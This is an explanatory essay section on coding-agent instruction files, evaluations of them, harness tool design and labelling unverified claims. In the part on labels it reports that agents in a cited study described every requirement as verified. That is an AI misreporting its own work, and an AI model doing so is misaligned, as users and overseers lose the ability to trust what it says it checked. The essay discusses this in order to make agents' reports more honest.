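Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* shows similar gains in March 2026. With the file, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 71% to 100%, GPT-5.3 Codex from 86% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57% to 86%. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, on only 21 tasks.

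A broader test found much less benefit. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Instruction files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points on the second set. None of these changes was statistically significant. The files also increased costs by more than 20% on average, because the agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

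The two results are compatible. Vercel's file pointed to facts that the models lacked, while many files in the larger study contained an overview of the project, which an agent can work out by looking around. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to requirements that the agent wouldn't find elsewhere. The command that runs the right tests is a good candidate, but the installed version of curl isn't, because the file will be wrong after the next update.

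A tool can report the current state of facts that change. One harness in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches* has an editing tool that accepts a replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once, then returns the resulting changes, so the agent can see them without reopening the file. The harness also puts the most relevant source files and a test file into the first message. It resolved 66.4% of its tasks, though that figure doesn't show how much either feature contributed. Both features add text to the context, which the agent has to process whether or not it needs it.

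### Labels for unchecked claims

Some claims will still reach the user unchecked, but the assistant can at least say which ones. Soldani's handbook labels claims about Claude Code "UNVERIFIED" when only a running installation could settle them, and lists the local check for each. This is more useful than a general warning that the text may contain errors, because the reader knows which claims to doubt and how to check them.

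An assistant could answer the curl question the same way: "`curl -h all` on this machine lists `--follow`. I haven't tested what it does after your server's redirect." This tells the user what the assistant checked, on which machine, and what it hasn't tested. If the assistant can't access the user's terminal, the label can include the command for the user to run.

The harness should take such labels from the log where it can. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the agents described every requirement as verified, so a label the model writes itself may be as unreliable as the claim beside it. Software can confirm that a command ran after the last edit and show its output, but it can't easily confirm that the command tested the claim. The user therefore needs to see the command as well as the word "checked".

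None of the studies of these designs measured how users respond to such labels. Users may skip the labels if a long answer has dozens, or assume that any claim without one has passed a check. Labelling only the claims that would change what the user does next should reduce skipping, but it could lead more users to assume that the other claims were checked, unless the assistant says it didn't check them.
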